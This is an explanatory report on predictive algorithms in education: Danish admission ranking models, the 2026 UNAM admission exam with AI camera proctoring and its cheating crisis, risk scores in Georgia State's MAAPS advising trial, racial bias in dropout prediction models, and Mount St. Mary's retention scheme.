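Overriding a ranking fairly is difficult even with a simple model. If a program has 100 places and an official moves up the applicant ranked 101st because illness had lowered her grades, the applicant ranked 100th loses his place, although nobody has looked at his circumstances. To treat both fairly, the official would have to review everyone near the cutoff, which starts to resemble quota 2.

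### How applicants would adapt

Some pupils already choose subjects to protect their grade average. *Flere veje, nye muligheder* (2022), a government reform proposal from Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, reports that a quarter of upper secondary pupils said they had avoided subjects that interested them for fear of lowering their average. Ranking applicants with a model would change which choices improve their chances. If pupils who take advanced mathematics complete their degrees more often, the model may give applicants with the subject higher scores. But the link may exist partly because determined pupils choose advanced mathematics. Once others take it just to raise their scores, the model's predictions become less reliable.

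The most accurate version of the transformer also used each applicant's ordered list of programs. Danish applicants currently gain nothing by misstating their preferences, because the admission system ignores this list when it ranks them. A model that used the list would give applicants a reason to include programs that improved their score instead of the ones they wanted.

### What completion leaves out

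The target counts only completion of the program that admitted the student, so someone who leaves physics after a year and graduates in engineering counts as a failure, though both the student and the country may be better off. Completion is also only one of Denmark's aims for admissions. The 2022 proposal listed greater social mobility, a better match between applicants and programs, more routes into higher education and less pressure over grades.

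A high chance of completion also does not show how much a place would benefit the applicant. Suppose one applicant has a 90% chance of finishing either medicine or engineering, while another has a 70% chance in medicine and 30% in engineering. A ranking for medicine would put the first applicant higher, but more students would be expected to graduate if the second studied medicine and the first studied engineering. The models seem to detect little of this kind of match. After adjusting for the student and the program, the models' predicted chance of completion was only 0.6 points higher for programs in the student's own field.

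In *The Allocation of Talent Under Perfect and Imperfect Information*, Petersen and Strabo (2026) use a mathematical model to show that a college choosing the best applicants for itself may draw in people who would be more productive elsewhere, which they call talent hoarding. Admission rules that focus on grades can then improve results for the students admitted while making society worse off. Danish data fit this prediction. A higher completion rate may therefore overstate the benefit to the country. This is not a reason to prefer the existing system, because the argument applies to grade averages as well as to predictive models.

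### Whether Denmark has acted on the study

Denmark has not adopted predictive ranking. *Optag af studerende på universiteterne* (2026), a position paper from the universities' association Danske Universiteter, describes the same two quotas that the researchers studied. The association wants to keep sorting most applicants by grades, partly because everyone can understand that criterion, and to make quota 2 slightly larger. The 2022 reform proposal relied on human assessment and a national entrance test, not an algorithm.

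Official advice on rejections also favours simple criteria. In February 2026, Uddannelses- og Forskningsstyrelsen reminded universities in *Adgangsbekendtgørelsen 2026* (2026) that they must give reasons when they reject an applicant. If they reject someone without reviewing the full application, the agency advises them to use a single objective criterion, so that the explanation stays simple and transparent. A grade average fits that advice far more easily than a probability calculated from dozens of grades.

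## The 2026 admission exam at Mexico's national university

The National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) used AI to guard against cheating on its admission exam. It still ranked applicants by their number of correct answers on a multiple-choice exam, whereas the Danish simulation tested a new score. In May and June 2026, more than 150,000 people competed for 21,962 places in UNAM's first fully online exam for its main undergraduate programs. An AI system from a contractor, Territorium Life, checked the applicants' camera feeds to assist human monitors. UNAM annulled about 2% of the tests, but the remaining scores were so unusual that it suspended enrolment and called about 58,000 people to take another exam in person.

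The exam has 120 questions and lasts three hours. UNAM fills each program from the highest score down until no places are left. It does not consider essays or personal circumstances, so an applicant who gets in by cheating takes a place from someone else. More than half of UNAM's new undergraduates come from its own high schools and do not compete in the exam.

### What UNAM knew beforehand

One clear benefit of going online was higher attendance. In-person exams had historically drawn 90 to 92% of applicants, while 98% took part in an earlier online exam for high school places, according to Fernanda Familiar's *La UNAM aplicará examen de admisión en línea con vigilancia de IA*. UNAM cancelled only 76 of the more than 90,000 tests in that exam, or 0.08%, each after an individual review. This could mean that few people cheated, or that the system missed most of those who did. If it caught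 one cheat in a hundred, for example, 76 cancellations would imply 7,600 cheats.

In November 2025, UNAM used the same platform for applicants to its open and distance-learning programs. Excélsior's *UNAM ignoró alertas en examen previo y llevó la prueba en línea* reports that a commission of experts, which UNAM appointed after the 2026 exam, later reviewed those results. The pattern of scores differed from 2024 at nine of 15 campuses or units, and from the 2021–2024 average at 12. The commission considered this only a relative anomaly, which is far from proof of cheating. But it found no record that anyone had assessed the changes before UNAM used the platform for a much larger exam.

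UNAM committed itself to remote supervision when it announced the online exam on January 12, 2026, but the technical terms weren't settled until it signed the contract on March 23. The contract was worth 41 million pesos, according to El Imparcial's *¿Qué es Territorium Life y quién es su dueño?* (2026), or about 270 pesos for each person who sat the exam. Toribio (2026), in *UNAM puso su examen de ingreso bajo vigilancia de la IA*, reports that the registrar's office hired the company without consulting the university's own computing specialists. UNAM set up a council to coordinate its work on AI a month after deciding to use automated supervision, as Gabriela Arévalo points out in OPE-IISUE's *Dossier Proceso de Admisión a la UNAM, 2026* (2026), a collection of essays by education researchers at the university.

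### Who decided to annul a test

In January, UNAM promised that the AI would only verify what happened during the exam and that trained staff would make the final decisions, according to El Cronista. The AI could report an incident but could not cancel a test. Toribio's account of the commission's final report describes five levels of review, the last being a "decision table" at UNAM, apparently a panel of university staff. Formally, the university decided every annulment. It is less clear who staffed the lower levels or how long a reviewer spent on each case.

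The reviewers' judgement mattered because some of the grounds for annulment were ambiguous. Those listed in SDP Noticias' *Examen de admisión UNAM será en línea* include looking away from the computer several times and reading the questions aloud. Some honest applicants look away while they think, or murmur a difficult question to themselves. Software can record that an applicant looked away six times, but someone has to decide whether this shows cheating.

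The AI still had considerable authority, because it influenced which applicants the reviewers examined. The exam produced roughly 450,000 hours of video (150,000 people for three hours each). UNAM spread the exam over 24 sessions, averaging 6,250 people each. Even if one monitor could follow 20 applicants at once, UNAM would have needed more than 300 monitors per session, and each monitor would have depended heavily on alerts. An applicant who triggered no alert would probably never reach even the first level of review.

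A chain of reviewers also protects innocent people better than it catches guilty ones. Suppose each of five levels can dismiss a case or pass it on, and each dismisses 10% of the genuine cases it receives. Only 59% of the genuine cases that the AI reported would then end in annulment (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Press reports give the number of annulled tests as either about 3,000 or about 3,800. The lower figure is 2% of the 150,000 people who sat the exam. The higher figure is about 2% of everyone who registered, if the 58,000 people later called back were a third of that group, as the dossier's introduction states. The two figures may come from applying the same percentage to different totals, or one could be an earlier count.

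UNAM published the exam results on July 17. Applicants with annulled tests had to request an appointment to see the evidence in person, and by late July those who had asked had a date, according to UNAM's *Una comisión técnica de expertas y expertos universitarios revisará el informe* (2026). An applicant who sees the evidence may be able to explain a movement that looked suspicious on video. But UNAM's notice described the appointments as a chance to learn the basis of the decision and did not mention any power to reverse it. The appointments also came weeks after the exam.

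It was also unclear who controlled the data that the cameras generated during the exam, which was the evidence most likely to decide a disputed annulment. Excélsior reports that the contract made Territorium Life responsible for handling the personal data it received from the registrar's office, but not the camera data.

### How many flagged applicants could be innocent

The contract set no error rates for the AI, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of 150,000 applicants cheat, and the system flags 30% of the cheaters and 1% of the honest applicants.

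| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 2,250 | 5,250 | 7,500 |
| Honest | 1,425 | 141,075 | 142,500 |
| Total | 3,675 | 146,325 | 150,000 |

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, yet 39% of the flagged applicants are innocent. Honest applicants outnumber cheats by 19 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. In general, if p is the share of applicants who cheat, d the share of cheats that the system flags and f the share of honest applicants it flags, then:

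Innocent share of those flagged = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

The proportion of flagged applicants who are innocent depends strongly on p, the base rate of cheating. With the same system, it would be 77% if 1% of applicants cheated and 23% if 10% did. Even if a university knows exactly how the software performs, it can't tell how likely a flagged applicant is to have cheated unless it knows how common cheating is.

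Human review can greatly reduce the number of honest applicants whose tests are annulled. If reviewers cleared four out of five flagged innocent applicants and mistakenly cleared one in ten flagged cheats, UNAM would annul 2,310 tests, 285 of them from honest people. The share from honest people would fall from 39% to 12%. But the number of cheats who got away would rise from 5,250 to 5,475. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can correct false positives but can't find false negatives.

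The 3,675 flags in the example happen to be close to the real number of annulments, but the real cases had already passed human review, so the share of innocent applicants among them may have been much lower than 39%.

Undetected cheating would also harm honest applicants. If all 5,250 undetected cheats scored high enough to get in, they would fill 24% of the 21,962 places. Nobody could tell the displaced applicants what had happened, and they would see only that they had scored below the cutoff.

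### Seven weeks between the first alarm and the results

The exam began on May 24, and on May 29 the UNAM office that built and scored it reported unusual results from the first eight sessions, according to Excélsior's *UNAM mantuvo examen pese a hallar trampas*. The distribution of scores had two peaks instead of the usual one, as if two different groups had taken the test, and some individual scores were extreme.

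On May 30 the registrar's office asked Territorium Life to check the platform's security. The company replied that it had recorded no attacks or technical faults, and the exam continued that weekend. After 16 of the 24 sessions, the scores clearly differed from the historical pattern. By then, applicants in the biological and health sciences and in the social sciences had taken the exam. The commission later concluded that UNAM had lost time it could have used to correct the problem or consider suspending the exam.

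On June 3 the registrar's office told the testing office to use new questions on the last two days of the exam, June 6 and 7. The testing office prepared ten replacement versions. The commission thought replacements should have been ready before the exam began.

UNAM then scheduled an in-person test for June 18 and 19 to check individual applicants with extreme scores, but threats of violence forced it to cancel the first session and move to another site. The testing office delivered the results on July 3. Two weeks later UNAM published the admission results anyway. The commission found that the university should have used those 14 days to examine the anomalies more closely. It also found that the registrar's office needed supervision from above and a procedure for postponing results when scores had changed so much.

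Forty-nine days passed between the first alarm and publication. At St George's, staff who knew that the screening program was biased failed to report it. At UNAM, the testing office reported the anomaly within a week, and its report reached the university's general secretariat, but nobody stopped the process.

Once the results were public, people outside the administration could also see the problem. Jonathan Girón, another contributor to the dossier, credits UNAM's open data policy with making the anomaly detectable but criticises the secrecy of the AI's criteria. According to Infobae's *La UNAM regresa a exámenes presenciales tras fracaso de la prueba* (2026), nine applicants to medicine had perfect scores; in earlier years even one was exceptional. UNAM announced the expert commission on July 21 and had suspended enrolment by July 25.

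### Why UNAM could not correct the results one by one

The commission published its first findings around August 1. The percentages below come from *Examen de control presencial* (2026) in Gaceta UNAM, the university's official gazette. The last two columns convert them into numbers of people out of 150,000.

| Correct answers out of 120 | Share, 2021–2025 | Share, 2026 | People at the old rate | People at the 2026 rate |
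|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5,250 | 24,450 |
| 110 or more | about 0.9% | 5.5% | 1,350 | 8,250 |

At these rates, more people scored at least 100 than there were places. About 19,200 more people reached that score than in earlier years, five or six times the number of annulled tests. Even if every annulment was correct, the annulled tests could account for only a small part of the increase.

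Cheating may explain only part of the excess. The commission found evidence of cheating but also pointed to flaws in the exam's design, changes in how students prepared and greater familiarity with digital tools, according to Excélsior's *Trampas, omisiones, fallas... las causas que detonaron la crisis en el examen*. The commission could not say how much each had contributed.

The figures also show why a high score could not serve as evidence against an individual. In an ordinary year, about 1,350 of 150,000 test-takers would have scored at least 110. If UNAM had annulled all 8,250 tests with such scores, at least one in six of the people it punished would probably have been honest, and more if preparation really had improved, but the scores did not show which ones. The rector, Leonardo Lomelí, acknowledged that the statistics revealed a general distortion but could not single out any applicant.

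Better camera evidence might have separated the two groups. But the commission concluded that remote supervision had not been enough to detect all misconduct, because the system could not observe some of it. Neither a high score nor a recording that showed no misconduct was therefore enough to establish whether an applicant had cheated.

Because applicants were ranked, undetected cheats had raised the cutoffs, which made the problem worse. UNAM could have corrected a single wrongful rejection by adding a place. But without knowing who had cheated, it could not work out which honest applicants would otherwise have got in, so it needed a remedy for everyone who might have been affected.

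### How the control exam worked

UNAM could have let the results stand, but some honest applicants would have lost their places to people who cheated. Retesting only the people it had admitted would have exposed many of the cheats but would not have helped the applicants they displaced. Retesting all 150,000 applicants would have taken longer, and most of them had little chance of a place.

As a middle option, the commission recommended that UNAM call everyone it had already selected and everyone whose online score would have been enough for the same program, campus and mode of study in at least one year from 2021 to 2026. For example, if a program's cutoffs in those years were 97, 95, 99, 98, 101 and 110, an applicant who scored 100 in 2026 had missed a place by ten points but would now get a second chance, because her score was above 95, the lowest of the six cutoffs. An applicant who scored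 94 would not, because that score would not have been enough even before the anomaly.

This rule included many of the likely victims without requiring anyone to prove who had cheated. But it relied on the disputed exam to decide who could take the new one, so it would exclude, for instance, a capable applicant whose online score was low because of a bad connection. The published rule also did not mention people whose tests UNAM had annulled. If they no longer had a valid score, it did not help those who had been wrongly accused.

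UNAM held the control exam from August 12 to 19 in Mexico City, León, Oaxaca and Tijuana. Applicants took it on tablets without an internet connection, with supervisors in the room, according to La Razón's *UNAM alista informe final sobre anomalías en examen de ingreso 2026* (2026). Only the new score counted towards a place. Lomelí said the original call for applications had allowed for such an exam, and UNAM stressed that an invitation to take it implied no wrongdoing.

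Toribio (2026) reported on August 1, in *Comisión Técnica de la UNAM no sabe aún qué pasó*, that the commission had recommended the exam without yet knowing whether fraud, hacking or platform faults had caused the anomaly. A retest can produce a usable ranking whatever went wrong the first time. An AI expert interviewed by Fuentes (2026), in *Experto en IA advierte que el examen de control UNAM no da*, objected that "repairing is not explaining" and that UNAM still had to establish which controls had failed and who had made the key decisions. The criticism is fair, but classes were about to start, so the university had good reason to repair the ranking first.

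UNAM admitted 20,923 people through the control exam, and another 16,543 took it without getting the place they wanted, according to Cabadas (2026), in *UNAM alista informe final sobre anomalías en proceso de ingreso 2026*. If these two groups include everyone who took the exam, the total was about 37,500, roughly 20,000 fewer than UNAM had called. The absence of the others is not evidence that they had cheated, because some may have accepted a place elsewhere or been unable to travel at short notice, and applicants whom UNAM had rejected in July may have doubted that a second attempt was worth it.

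A lower score on the second exam would also be poor evidence that a person had cheated on the first. People chosen for high scores on one exam tend to do somewhat worse on the next, because part of a high score is luck. Across thousands of applicants, however, comparing the two scores could help estimate how much the online exam had inflated scores, particularly if UNAM allowed for this expected fall.

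### Who paid for the remedy

Lomelí apologised to applicants who had earned their places honestly and now had to compete for them again. They had to prepare for another exam at short notice, and some had to travel to one of four cities. Classes began on August 31 instead of August 10. Some honest applicants must have lost places they had fairly won, because no exam measures ability perfectly. Someone whose ability is exactly at the cutoff will pass only about half the time, so having to pass twice is a real disadvantage.

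Honest applicants also fell under suspicion. Daniel Cobos Marín and Santiago Rodríguez write in the dossier that people on social media stigmatized the applicants by calling them cheats. Those who had cheated without being caught faced the same retest as everyone else, so they lost their advantage but were not punished.

UNAM reduced some of the harm by offering 2,024 more places, apparently mostly outside the most popular programs, to people who had taken the control exam without success. This led to 1,743 more admissions, according to Gaceta UNAM's *Informe final y primeras medidas* (2026). Together with those admitted through the control exam, that made 22,666 students, about 700 more than the places originally on offer. But a place in another program or city does not fully compensate for a lost place in medicine.

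The contractor lost its contract early, and UNAM planned to fine it 4 million pesos, a tenth of the contract's value. A collective remedy burdens everyone in the affected group, including people who did nothing wrong. That may be justified when individual guilt is impossible to establish, but it gives a university a strong reason to find out beforehand whether its supervision works.

### The contractor's defence and the missing measures

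Territorium Life replied on May 30 that it had found no attacks or faults. This could be true even if its supervision missed most of the cheating, because the platform could still have delivered every question and recorded every answer correctly. The company later gave the commission its own hypothesis about what had happened, but Excélsior did not describe it.

The contract gives the company another possible defence. A technical annex required continuous and precise automated monitoring, but the main measurable targets were for help desk response times. Territorium Life could have met those targets even if its AI had caught nobody. Toribio reported in September that the commission found UNAM had not set any measures of the system's effectiveness. "Precise" could have meant that the AI rarely accused honest people, caught most cheats, or both, and the contract set no number for either.

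UNAM could have tested this before the exam. Suppose 2,000 volunteers had taken a practice exam honestly, with a supervisor in the room to confirm it, and another 300 had broken the rules on instruction. If the system had flagged 1% of the first group and 30% of the second, UNAM would have known the false alarm rate to within about half a percentage point and the detection rate to within about five points before deciding whether to proceed. Volunteers may behave differently from applicants with a place at stake, so the real detection rate could have been lower, but a rough figure would still have been more useful than help-desk times.

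UNAM would have been responsible even with better figures, because it chose the contractor, set the targets, designed an exam whose questions could leak between sessions and published the results despite its statisticians' warning. Arévalo also rejects the idea that Mexicans are especially prone to fraud, since researchers have documented similar irregularities in AI-supervised remote exams elsewhere. Her colleague Sebastián Plá argues that cheating is inherent in this kind of exam, and that people blame any failure on the candidates instead of the test. The commission found several causes, which supports part of his argument, but it also found that some applicants had cheated.

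### The final report and the return to in-person exams

The commission delivered its final report on September 4, after almost six weeks of work, including interviews with the heads of the offices involved and with Territorium Life. It recommended that a single body run the whole process, from writing the questions to releasing the results, with a permanent committee of specialists to advise it. In 2026 the testing office could see that the scores were wrong, but the registrar's office dealt with the contractor and published the results. A single body would at least have had both the evidence and the power to act on it.

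The commission also recommended in-person exams on computers, which it considered the most secure format for now. Lomelí acknowledged the university's failures and promised that future entrance exams would be held in person at several sites, on preloaded devices. He also promised to reform both offices and said that investigations into who was responsible would continue. In *Compromiso con la transparencia y la rendición de cuentas*, UNAM's lawyers had already announced three audits.

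The next admission exam on UNAM's pre-crisis calendar was for its open and distance-learning programs. It was scheduled for November 6 to 10, 2026, with results due on December 3. If the university kept to that calendar and to the rector's promise, applicants took the exam with human supervisors present, even for degrees they will study online.

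## Risk scores and student advising at Georgia State University

Student advisers have limited time, and many universities use software to help decide which students should get it. Georgia State University in Atlanta tested intensive advising guided by such software in a randomized trial, and more of the students assigned to it graduated. However, the trial did not test the software separately, and researchers who later studied the advisers' decisions had no access to the software's risk scores.

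### How an early-warning score works

A university or its supplier builds an early-warning score by fitting a model to past students' records to predict who left without a degree. It then applies the model to current students and sorts them into bands such as low, moderate and high risk. Advisers see each student's band on a dashboard and decide whether to call the student and what to suggest.

Georgia State used Navigate, a product of the company EAB. More than 500 schools used Navigate by 2021, according to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021). Feathers, who reported that investigation, found that EAB trained each school's model on two to ten or more years of that school's own student outcomes. Georgia State's advisers could see a student's risk score, but the student could not. The system also alerted advisers when a student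 strayed from the path associated with success in past records.

A warning is useful only if an adviser has time to act on it. Georgia State had cut its caseload from 700 students per adviser to 300. If an adviser has 1,200 hours a year for students, that cut raises the time available per student from 1.7 hours to four. At the trial's ratio of 150 students per adviser, each student would have eight hours.

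### What the MAAPS trial found

The trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), began in 2016 at 11 large public universities and covered more than 10,000 students who had low incomes or whose parents had not graduated from college. Half were randomly assigned to advisers who reviewed their degree plans regularly, watched for early alerts and contacted students before they asked for help. The other half received their university's usual advising.

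At Georgia State, 1,037 students took part in the trial, 520 of them in the MAAPS group. Five specially trained advisers worked with this group, usually three at a time. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four years, the MAAPS group had a grade average 0.16 points higher than the control group's and had earned six more credits. The independent evaluation, Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, found that 68% of the MAAPS group had a bachelor's degree after six years, compared with 61% of the control group. That evaluation covered 964 of the students, excluding those who had proved ineligible or had opted out.

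Seven percentage points is about 34 more graduates in a group of 488. The standard error is three points, so the data are compatible with a gain of 1 to 13 points.

Black students account for almost all of the gain. Their graduation rate was 70% in the MAAPS group and 55% in the control group. For other students, the rates were 69% and 68%. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students may have benefited more because they received more advising, but they averaged only about 10% more contacts with advisers over four years (23.3, compared with 21.2 for other students). That difference does not easily explain a gain of 15 points for Black students and one point for other students. The contacts may have differed in content, or Black students may have faced more problems that an adviser could solve.

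The trial measured the combined effect of a package that included smaller caseloads, trained advisers, degree planning and alerts. It can't show what the risk score added, because Georgia State's control students also had advisers who used data and contacted them proactively, though less intensively. To isolate the score's effect, a university would have to give two groups of advisers the same caseloads and training, and show the score to only one group.

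### Why only Georgia State improved

Across all 11 universities, 70% of students in each group graduated. Georgia State was the only university with a significant gain. At the University of California, Riverside, graduation rates were almost the same in both groups, but persistence (having graduated or still being enrolled at least half-time) was five percentage points lower in the MAAPS group, mainly because fewer of its students were still enrolled without a degree (20, compared with 38 in the control group).

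*Proactive Advising*, the organisers' own account, published by the University Innovation Alliance, reported significant results at three universities as of autumn 2019. After six years, however, only Georgia State's graduation result was both significant and positive.

Ithaka S+R offers several explanations. Georgia State made the MAAPS adviser each student's only adviser, which suited its centralised system. At eight other universities, students kept an adviser in their department, and some departmental advisers questioned why the new ones were needed. Six universities lost staff, which pushed caseloads well above 150 students. A few had no working alert system in the first half of the program, and others had systems in which advisers had to search for the relevant information. Georgia State also ran the program for six years, while the others stopped after three.

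These explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test them separately. Another university also made the MAAPS adviser a student's only adviser and saw no gain, though it had two advisers instead of the planned three and set up its alerts late. The extra years probably do not explain the whole difference, because Georgia State's students were already ahead after four years, only one year after the other programs ended. Georgia State's advisers also did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere did. The evaluators think its alert tools and support systems were better.

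Chance may also have played a part. The evaluators tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.10. Two of the 22 results were significant, about as many as would be expected if the program had no effect anywhere. Georgia State's graduation result has a p-value of 0.018, which is fairly strong evidence from a single test but weaker evidence when it is the best result among 11 universities. The earlier gains in grades and credits make a real effect more likely, although they come from the same students.

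### Testing whether advisers used their own knowledge

If advising did help, the advisers may have known things about students that were not in the software's data. Georgia State's trial was unusually well suited to studying this because the advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they made in each, such as correcting a schedule or recommending career counselling.

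Schechtman and colleagues define what they call expertly targeted action. Let X be the student's administrative record, U something relevant that only the adviser knows, A the adviser's action and Y the later outcome, with U, A and Y each either 0 or 1. Write Δ(u) for the amount by which the action raises the chance of a good outcome when U = u. An action is expertly targeted if three conditions hold:

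- Δ(u) > 0, so the action helps this student.
- P(A = 1 | do(U = u), X) > P(A = 1 | do(U = 1 − u), X), so the adviser acts because of what they know. The "do" means changing U while leaving the student's record as it is.
- Δ(u) > Δ(1 − u), so the action helps this student more than it would help someone with the same record but different circumstances.

One student, for instance, had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser found classes in buildings close together. The same schedule would be of little help to a student who could easily walk across campus.

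Nobody can observe Δ directly, so the researchers tested for a weaker relation, between an adviser's action and the outcome among students with the same record. Their null hypothesis was that no such relation exists. They paired students with nearly identical records and, for each pair, swapped the two students' interventions with a probability of one half. They repeated the swapping many times, producing a shuffled version of the data each time.

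Suppose two students have the same record. One worked on a degree plan with an adviser and earned high grades, while the other did neither. Action and outcome match for both students in the real data, but for neither student if the adviser's actions are swapped between them. If the real data contain more matches than almost all the shuffled versions, the adviser's actions contain information about outcomes that is missing from the records. If 19 of 1,000 shuffled versions have more matches than the real data, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.02. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, because advisers may direct some interventions at students who are already in trouble.

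After they removed students with incomplete data, 424 students and 3,507 meetings remained. Five of the 20 kinds of intervention passed:

| Intervention | What it predicted |
|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | Higher grades |
| Recommending a schedule | Enrolment in the next term |
| Asking the student to make an appointment | Lower grades |
| Correcting a schedule | Lower grades |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | Lower grades |

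These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions (67%), which is the basis for the finding that two in three interventions were plausibly targeted using information the algorithm did not have.

### Why passing the test does not prove expertise

Expertly targeted interventions are normally linked to outcomes, so an intervention with no such link is unlikely to be expertly targeted. An exception could arise if advisers found students who were about to fail and helped them just enough to reach the average. The help would then cancel out the students' higher risk, and the test would find no link. Schechtman and colleagues assume that such exact cancellation does not happen.

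The link can also arise without expertise. An adviser who handed out useful degree plans at random would improve outcomes without targeting anyone. The link would also appear if an adviser sensed which students were struggling but gave them useless advice. The researchers prove that data on records, actions and outcomes alone can never show whether advisers have expertise, because exactly the same data can arise with or without it.

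Three of the five interventions were associated with lower grades. This could mean that advisers reached students who were already struggling or that their advice did harm. The effect of recommending a schedule is hard to judge for a different reason, since a student who asks about next term's classes probably already plans to return.

The figure of two in three is also based on a generous count, because once a kind of intervention passed the test, every use of it was included, even routine ones. Advisers recommended a schedule to most students by default, so many of those recommendations may have involved no special knowledge. However, the test could easily have missed expertise in rarer interventions.

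A more serious limitation is that, apart from the current semester, the record the researchers used contained only what the university knew at enrolment, such as high school grades, test scores and family finances. If an adviser called a student because of a failing grade last term, the test could count that grade as information the algorithm lacked, even if the software had sent an alert about it. The test therefore compares advisers with a hypothetical model that gets no new information about students after they enrol, which is weaker than Georgia State's actual system.

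### What the advisers' notes added

The advisers also wrote 1,888 comments on their meetings, which give better evidence of what they knew. Two students made similar requests, but the right advice depended on the details. One adviser learned that a student was uncomfortable in a mathematics course and wanted to take it in the summer. The adviser supported withdrawing because the student had already passed two summer courses. The other student wanted a break from mathematics but needed more credits, and the adviser urged that student to take the course.

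Other notes describe a student with no permanent home, one who was in college mainly to please a parent, and one who hoped to transfer. A university could try to collect such facts, but students might not want them in a database, and many circumstances are too rare for a model to learn from.

The notes also show more ordinary reasons. Of the 166 reasons advisers gave for asking a student to make an appointment, 109 were low engagement, mostly because students had missed appointments or never made one. Software could easily track this. The notes show that personal knowledge sometimes changed a decision, but not how often, because advisers commented on only some meetings and chose what to include.

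### What the missing scores mean for accountability

The researchers could not obtain the risk scores for the MAAPS students or details of the model that produced them, so they could not measure how often advisers followed or overrode the scores, or whether the overrides were right. In the admissions field experiment, by contrast, researchers knew which score the officers saw for every applicant.

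The missing risk scores matter for students too. If a student dropped out without ever hearing from an adviser, a low score might be the reason, or the adviser might have ignored a high one. Without a record of the score, nobody can tell whether to correct the model or the advising, or check whether the model missed students in some groups more often than in others. Accountability requires a record of the scores shown to advisers as well as what the advisers did.

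Keeping the scores would take little effort, since one score per semester for 520 students over 12 regular semesters comes to 6,240 numbers. The university would also need to record the date of each score, the version of the model and whether an adviser opened the score. It would need that last record because a score can't influence advising if nobody looks at it.

### Race as a predictor

Georgia State does not use race in its alerts, but other universities have. In October 2020, Feathers used Texas's public records law to request risk scores broken down by race, gender and major (*EAB risk score reports (University Of Houston)*, 2020). Data from four public universities showed that Navigate rated Black students as high risk at two to four times the rate of White students. Nearly all the schools whose models The Markup examined used race as an input, and in several models it was listed among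 the most influential inputs.

Administrators at some of these schools, including Texas A&M University, had not known that their model used race. Advisers rarely received any explanation of the scores or training in how to use them, although EAB says it gives each school a report on its model's accuracy and variables, and a new one whenever it updates the model.

A feature called Major Explorer made the disparity more worrying because it showed advisers how a student's risk might fall in a different major. Experts told The Markup that this could push Black students out of science and mathematics. The comparison is also a poor guide to how a student would do after switching. If similar students graduate more often in sociology than in physics, the reason may be that they chose sociology, and a physics student who switches reluctantly may do no better. At Georgia State, 16% of Black students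 in the trial were majoring in science, technology, engineering or mathematics in spring 2020, the same share as among other students. This is some evidence against steering there, though it does not show how many had started in those fields.

A model may flag Black students more often without making more mistakes about them, since students who face more obstacles may really be more likely to leave. To find the mistakes, researchers have to compare predictions with what happened to the students. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, trained four common types of model on a national survey of students who were in tenth grade in 2002 to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. About 77% of the models' predictions were correct.

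The table shows results for one type of model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A flag means the model predicts that the student will not graduate. The flag rates and the last column are calculated from the published error and graduation rates.

| Group | Did not graduate | Flagged | Graduates wrongly flagged | Non-graduates missed | Share of flagged students who graduated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
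| Black | 44% | 40% | 19% | 33% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 40% | 21% | 28% | 34% |
| White | 28% | 18% | 12% | 65% | 47% |
| Asian | 27% | 12% | 6% | 73% | 37% |

The model overstated the differences between groups in the risk of not graduating. Black students were about 1.6 times as likely as White students not to graduate, but the model flagged them about 2.2 times as often. Among students who graduated, the model had flagged Black and Hispanic students at a higher rate than White or Asian students. Yet a flag was more often correct for Black students than for White students, because a larger share of Black students left without a degree.

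If a flag leads to an offer of help, a false positive leads only to an unnecessary meeting. Missing a student who needs help is the worse error, and the model would make it for most of the White and Asian students who needed help. If a flag leads an adviser to suggest an easier major, false positives cause the harm, and they affect Black and Hispanic students most.

### What universities and vendors changed

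After the investigation, Texas A&M removed the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for models without race. The University of Houston changed nothing. EAB told The Markup that it was reviewing the use of demographic data with its customers, who disagreed about the data's value. It now advises schools to check how well their models perform for different groups. *Navigating Bias in Predictive Modeling* (2023), a white paper from another vendor, Civitas Learning, criticises models that simply mark down everyone in a group with a lower success rate and recommends looking for the behaviour behind the difference. Neither company's guidance gives error rates by race for its own models.

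Removing race from a model may change little. Gándara and colleagues cite a study of Virginia community colleges in which leaving out sensitive attributes changed accuracy by less than 1%, and one of a large research university in which racial disparities largely persisted with or without those attributes. Other inputs, such as postcode and family income, can stand in for race, as school ratings could in GRADE. Gándara and colleagues also tried four technical methods of reducing bias, and the most effective narrowed the gaps without closing them. The difficulty may be partly due to missing information. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* notes that models often lack data on factors such as campus climate and family support, which may matter particularly for minority students.

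*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* reviews claims that keeping race in a model improves predictions and that ignoring it is a form of "color-blind" racism. It also reviews the objection that predictions that use race are harder to act on. An adviser can do something about a missed class or an unpaid bill, but not about a student's race.

Georgia State's results suggest that how a university responds to an alert matters at least as much as which inputs the system uses. The system and advisers did not use race, but they initiated more contact with Black students than with others, and Black students gained the most from the program.

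### Mount St. Mary's University: predicting who will leave in order to remove them

In 2015 Simon Newman, the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, also wanted to identify likely dropouts, but his aim was to raise the university's retention rate. Retention affects college rankings, and *Mount St. Mary’s president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment* (Scott, 2016) reported that about a quarter of the university's students did not return for a second year. Newman planned to use a survey of new students to find 20 to 25 who were likely to leave, and to have them go before September 25. Students who left by then would not be counted in the retention rate, according to a student newspaper article reprinted in FIRE's *Mount President’s Attempt to Improve Retention Rate Included Seeking Dismissal*. The university would offer them a refund, according to WBEZ's *Mount St. Mary’s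 president resigns in the wake of “bunnies” comment*.

Newman expected this to raise retention by 4 to 5%, according to emails quoted by The College Reporter (2016). That estimate fits a class of about 400. If 300 students would return, the retention rate is 75%. If 25 of the other 100 leave before the count, the rate rises to 80% (300 of 375), even though the same 300 students return.

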